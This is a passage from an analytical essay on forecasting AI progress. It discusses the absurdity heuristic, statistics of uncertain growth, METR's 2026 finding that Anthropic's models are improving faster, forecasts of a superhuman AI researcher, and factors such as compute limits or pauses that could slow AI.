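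The argument does support the reply to MacAskill. Growth as fast as today's can last for only about 80 more centuries, so we live in one of the fastest-growing centuries there will ever be. If great changes tend to happen when technology is advancing quickly, a great change this century would be less surprising, though we still need evidence about AI to expect one.

### Absurd claims and impressive charts

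Some people will still find these forecasts absurd after working through all the priors. Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023) suggests this is because most people alive today are used to stable times and can't truly imagine living through rapid historical change. If so, their reaction reflects the stability of recent decades more than how likely the forecasts are.

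Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, describes three situations in which how absurd a claim seems is a bad guide to whether it is true. The first is when we know the underlying laws. Almost everything falls when we let go of it, but anyone who can calculate the forces on a helium balloon should expect it to rise. The second is when good general evidence, such as statistics, ought to override our impression of what is plausible. The third is when the world changes so much that past appearances stop being a guide, which he thinks is normal over fifty years. In 1913, the radio pioneer Lee de Forest was accused of fraud for telling investors that people would soon be able to send the human voice across the Atlantic.

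Yudkowsky claims that over the past few centuries people would have done better to say "I don't know" than to judge the future by what seemed absurd. But he doesn't conclude that anything can happen. As far as anyone knows, none of the 20th century's surprises violated conservation of energy.

One reader objected that he had picked his examples in hindsight, and recalled a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half were right or close. This is a good objection, because most absurd predictions never came true. Whether calling something absurd is worse than admitting ignorance depends on how confident the speaker is. Suppose someone dismisses ten claims and one comes true. A common way to score forecasts is to multiply the probabilities the forecaster gave to what happened. Giving every claim a 1% chance scores about 0.009, roughly nine times the score for giving each one 50%. Giving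 every claim 0.1% scores about the same as 50%, and anything lower does worse. The best score would have come from giving each claim 10%. So a sense of absurdity is useful evidence, as long as we don't turn it into near certainty.

We also can't avoid dismissing some claims because they sound absurd. Astral Codex Ten's *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* defends having made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. Someone could calculate that it would cost ten times its budget, but that assumes the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. A study of their past projects would assume they aren't hiding a secret construction technology. Every argument eventually dismisses some possibility as too absurd to check. Scott Alexander advises tracking our predictions. If the things we give a 1% chance happen a third of the time,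 we are dismissing claims too quickly.

The opposite mistake is to accept any strange claim that comes with a chart. When Alexander was young, a friend recommended a book about extrasensory perception (ESP) that cited many studies. The only rebuttals he could find were ridicule, which didn't help him judge the evidence. But a book full of studies isn't strong evidence if people can easily produce such books about things that aren't real.

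The same applies to charts. Suppose that one of 1,000 wild claims is true and that it comes with an impressive chart. If 10% of the false claims do too, a claim with a chart has only about a 1% chance of being true. For the chart to raise that chance to 15%, no more than about 1 in 176 false claims could have one as good. It is hard to believe that such charts are so rare when forecasters can use a logarithmic scale and choose what to plot and where to start. Von Foerster's chart of world population fitted nearly two thousand years of data and implied that the population would become infinite last month.

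A chart is better evidence if its author drew it before the results came in, because a false trend would probably have failed by now. METR's chart of time horizons has matched later results so far, which is a good reason to take the trend in software tasks seriously, however strange its predictions for the next few years look. The claim that longer time horizons will lead to explosive economic growth hasn't been tested this way.

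## Are surprises more likely to speed AI up or slow it down?

Someone who calls an extrapolation of AI's trend conservative, meaning more likely to prove too low than too high, assumes that most surprises will speed AI up.

### How uncertainty changes the average

Uncertainty about growth makes the average outcome larger than the central one, even if growth is as likely to be lower than expected as higher. Suppose output grows at a steady rate for 75 years, and a forecaster's best guess for that rate is 3% a year, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. There is then about a two-thirds chance that the rate is between 2% and 4%. If the rate follows a bell curve and growth compounds continuously, final output as a multiple of today's is

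median = e^(0.03 × 75) ≈ 9.5

mean = e^(0.03 × 75 + (0.01 × 75)²/2) ≈ 12.6

Compounding makes the mean higher than the median. Output ends up at 20 times today's level if growth is 4% and 4.5 times if it is 2%, and the first figure is twice as far above the median as the second is below it.

This doesn't make the median forecast conservative, in the sense of being too low. Output still has an even chance of passing 9.5 times today's level, and only about a 35% chance of passing the mean of 12.6 times. The mean is the right figure for a government that wants to know its average future tax revenue.

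Uncertainty about growth raises expected output, but it also delays the expected date of reaching a given level of output. Output takes 75 years to reach 9.5 times today's level at 3% growth, about 56 years at 4% and about 113 years at 2%. If 2% and 4% are equally likely, the expected time is about 84 years, rather than 75. Neither effect shows which kind of surprise is more likely.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

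Of the surprises that could speed AI up, forecasters watch most closely for AI research feedback, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. On 5 November 2026, METR published the most direct evidence of this feedback so far, from a study it conducted inside Anthropic.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from mid-August. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

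METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

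METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research.

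Outsiders can examine the 1.9, but they can't check much of the rest, including the 80%. METR reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger gain for the researchers themselves. If better methods and more training compute each account for half of progress, and compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes nine times the labour. Allowing for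 a smaller effect from AI, Cotra gets a range of four to nine times. She then adjusts upward because researchers have already used up the easier ideas, arriving at a rough guess of ten. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelve times.

The speed-up might come from reasoning training rather than AI agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited AI agents then, because they weren't good enough. Anthropic's trend did not change until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. In that case, progress in the industry's best models has sped up once, by about a factor of two, and Anthropic has caught up.

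Another possibility is that one unusually good model explains part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's data and found that they fit quite well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, but not with a jump alone. Mowshowitz thinks the public models could support the single-jump explanation, but that the unreleased models in METR's data rule it out.

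These objections don't refute the speed-up, but they make its cause, and therefore its future, less certain. If reasoning training caused it, progress should continue at a steady new pace, whereas if AI was doing more and more of the research, the pace should keep rising.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second acceleration has appeared at OpenAI, in pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the company trains it on particular skills. OpenAI reports it as the logarithm of perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 10 predicts the next word about as well as a random guess among ten equally likely words.

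Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

Much of the recent pace could come from a backlog of delayed progress arriving at once. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely the explanation, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default. If it is right, the average since late 2022, roughly 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the future than the latest pace.

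Loss is also an imperfect measure of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, a difference it attributes largely to reinforcement learning. So far, the faster fall in loss hasn't produced a matching speedup in broader measures of capability. METR's tentative explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

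### Forecasts of a superhuman researcher in 2027

The *AI 2027* team brought its forecasts forward because of METR's findings at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

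They forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers with no AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. Now all of them expect it in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

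| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, using only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Only the first method assumes that automation will speed up progress further. The other three get to 2027 or 2028 by extending recent trends, so the forecast doesn't depend on runaway feedback. But the four methods aren't independent, because they rely heavily on Anthropic's data and its employees' reports. If the true speed-up is nearer the bottom of METR's range, all four dates would be later.

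The forecast that a superhuman researcher will arrive in 2027 also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it leaves out one of the main surprises that could slow AI down. If someone gives the forecast a 60% chance on that assumption, and puts the chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it at 25%, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.75, or 45%.

### Which links in the feedback are strong?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the question of how soon AI will automate AI research from the question of whether progress will then keep accelerating. He sees strong new evidence for early automation but only moderate evidence for continued acceleration, which depends on three links:

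- **Better AI provides more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he did. About two years' worth of improvement in AI produced far more useful labour than he expected.
- **More labour produces more research effort overall.** He has changed his mind only slightly here, because researchers still need compute to test ideas. Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. But compute could still cap progress at several times today's pace.
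- **More research effort produces better AI.** He thinks this link is a bit stronger than before, since some recent progress seems to have come from research becoming easier.

Davidson concludes that the evidence doesn't yet settle the question. Under Cotra's square-root assumption, if AI multiplies research labour by 100 while compute for experiments stays fixed, research output rises only tenfold. It rises even less if some experiments can't be replaced by any amount of thinking. However, automated research could still make AI progress much faster than it is today without making it accelerate forever.

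### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Forecasts can also be too low because they extrapolate from today's uses of AI. Epoch AI criticises the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise output by 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu assumes that language models can help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, and that automating 23% of those is worth the cost, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. If AI makes each of these 15% cheaper, the same money buys about 17.6% more, and 4.6% of 17.6% is roughly 0.8%.

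Epoch thinks this is a reasonable forecast for slightly better versions of current language models. But a similar forecast based on the computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 list of what AI could do would have missed most of what followed. The list left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, all of which became important within a decade.

This is a strong objection to Acemoglu's calculation. It is weaker against a forecast that extends METR's time-horizon trend, because that trend already includes tasks that earlier models couldn't do at all. The forecast would still leave out abilities that METR's tasks don't test, such as skilled physical work.

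### What could slow progress down?

Compute can't keep growing fourfold a year indefinitely. In a model by Becker, Parker Whitfill and Ben Snodin, all improvements in methods depend on compute, so halving compute's growth rate eventually halves the pace of progress. A milestone that would have taken three years then takes six. In *Straight lines on graphs*, Becker warns that the model may underestimate progress if AI adds enough research labour to outweigh the slower growth in compute.

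Money has not been the limit so far. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in early 2026, which pays for more compute. But growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, became a larger share of the total, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold. For the total to keep growing at that pace, Anthropic would have to keep growing tenfold a year at a much larger size.

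Other companies may not be getting the same help from AI. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own progress. This fits nostalgebraist's suggestion that the change at Anthropic had causes specific to that company. It could also mean that Anthropic uses AI in research more effectively, in which case others might copy it.

Progress on tasks that computers can check may also fail to carry over to other work. In Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR acknowledges that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. This matters for the feedback because deciding which experiments to run is messier than coding them. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs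 of life".

Local votes against data centres could slow construction as well. A company that loses a vote can often build elsewhere, so a single defeat would probably delay it by months. Opposition in many places at once would be harder to avoid, especially where electricity is already scarce.

A deliberate pause or a legal ban could have a larger effect than any of these. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprints a joint statement in which the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence, among others, argue that society may need "the option to buy time". They also describe the main obstacle, which is the intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for slower progress on 12 September, midway through the period when METR was finding that his company had sped up.

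A partial pause might only postpone progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to set limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. As Lorica notes, companies could respond by relying more on reinforcement learning, or could spend the wait finding better training methods. If they did, their models might improve suddenly when the pause ended, as OpenAI's did after two years of stalled pretraining.

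### Surprises already in the trend

Many of the surprises on both lists have happened before, so the trend already reflects them. Reasoning models drove the acceleration that Epoch AI measured, so a forecaster who extends that trend and then adds extra speed in case someone invents a similar method is counting the same thing twice. The trend also includes OpenAI's trouble with pretraining. AI's measured abilities kept improving throughout, so another stall of that size at one company is no reason to lower the forecast.

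A forecast should depart from the trend only for surprises with little or no precedent in the data. The main one that could speed AI up is AI doing a growing share of AI research. A lasting fall in the growth of compute or a deliberate pause across the industry could slow it down. Weak links in the economy could also delay the effects of AI without slowing AI itself.

Over the next year or two, a surprise seems more likely to speed AI up. Some of the feedback has probably begun, whereas a slowdown in compute takes time to affect models, and companies have strong reasons not to pause. After about 2030, a surprise seems more likely to slow AI down. Staying on trend until then would require compute to keep growing at an extraordinary rate for several more years, and if the feedback were strong enough to cause a runaway acceleration, it would probably have done so by then. A pause is the main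 exception, because governments could impose one at any time.

The answer also depends on which trend the forecaster extends. AI's help with research had little effect on the trend from 2019 to 2025, so more help could push progress above that trend. The pace since October 2025 already includes whatever help AI now gives, so only a further increase in that help would push progress above it.

### When the latest data lie above the trend

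A single impressive result can make a trend look much steeper than it is. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored far above the company's earlier models. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that, if the trend is allowed to change at the previous model, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 index points a year, more than a fourfold increase. The next model, Opus 4.7, came from a smaller family and landed close to the old line. By November, METR's estimate for the whole year was 1.9 times the old pace, so a forecast that extended the April jump would have been far too aggressive, while one that ignored it would have been too cautious.

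A forecaster in this position should treat AI's current level and its future pace separately. Suppose that in October 2025 a milestone was six years away at the old pace. If AI then made two years' worth of progress in one year, four years' worth would remain in October 2026 instead of five, whatever caused the gain. How long the remaining progress takes would depend on the pace after that.

| What happens after October 2026 | Years to the milestone |
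|---|---|
| The pace starts at twice the old rate and doubles every year | 1.3 |
| The pace stays at twice the old rate | 2.0 |
| The pace settles at 1.63 times the old rate | 2.5 |
| The pace returns to the old rate | 4.0 |
| The pace falls to half the old rate | 8.0 |

Four of the five cases reach the milestone before the old trend's date, which is five years away, but three take longer than the two years implied by the latest pace. If the cases were equally likely, an assumption made here just for illustration, only the old trend would be conservative in direction. The median time to the milestone would be 2.5 years, and the slowest case would raise the mean to about 3.5.

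The forecaster should therefore accept the new level, unless it comes from a measurement error or from gains that only show up on tests. The forecaster should also move part of the way towards the new pace, depending on how many separate models support the change and whether its cause is likely to last. A boost from a backlog of old research will end when the backlog runs out, but AI's help with research could keep growing. Measurements in 2027 should help distinguish these causes, because progress at Anthropic will have to exceed its new pace if the feedback from AI's help with research is getting stronger.
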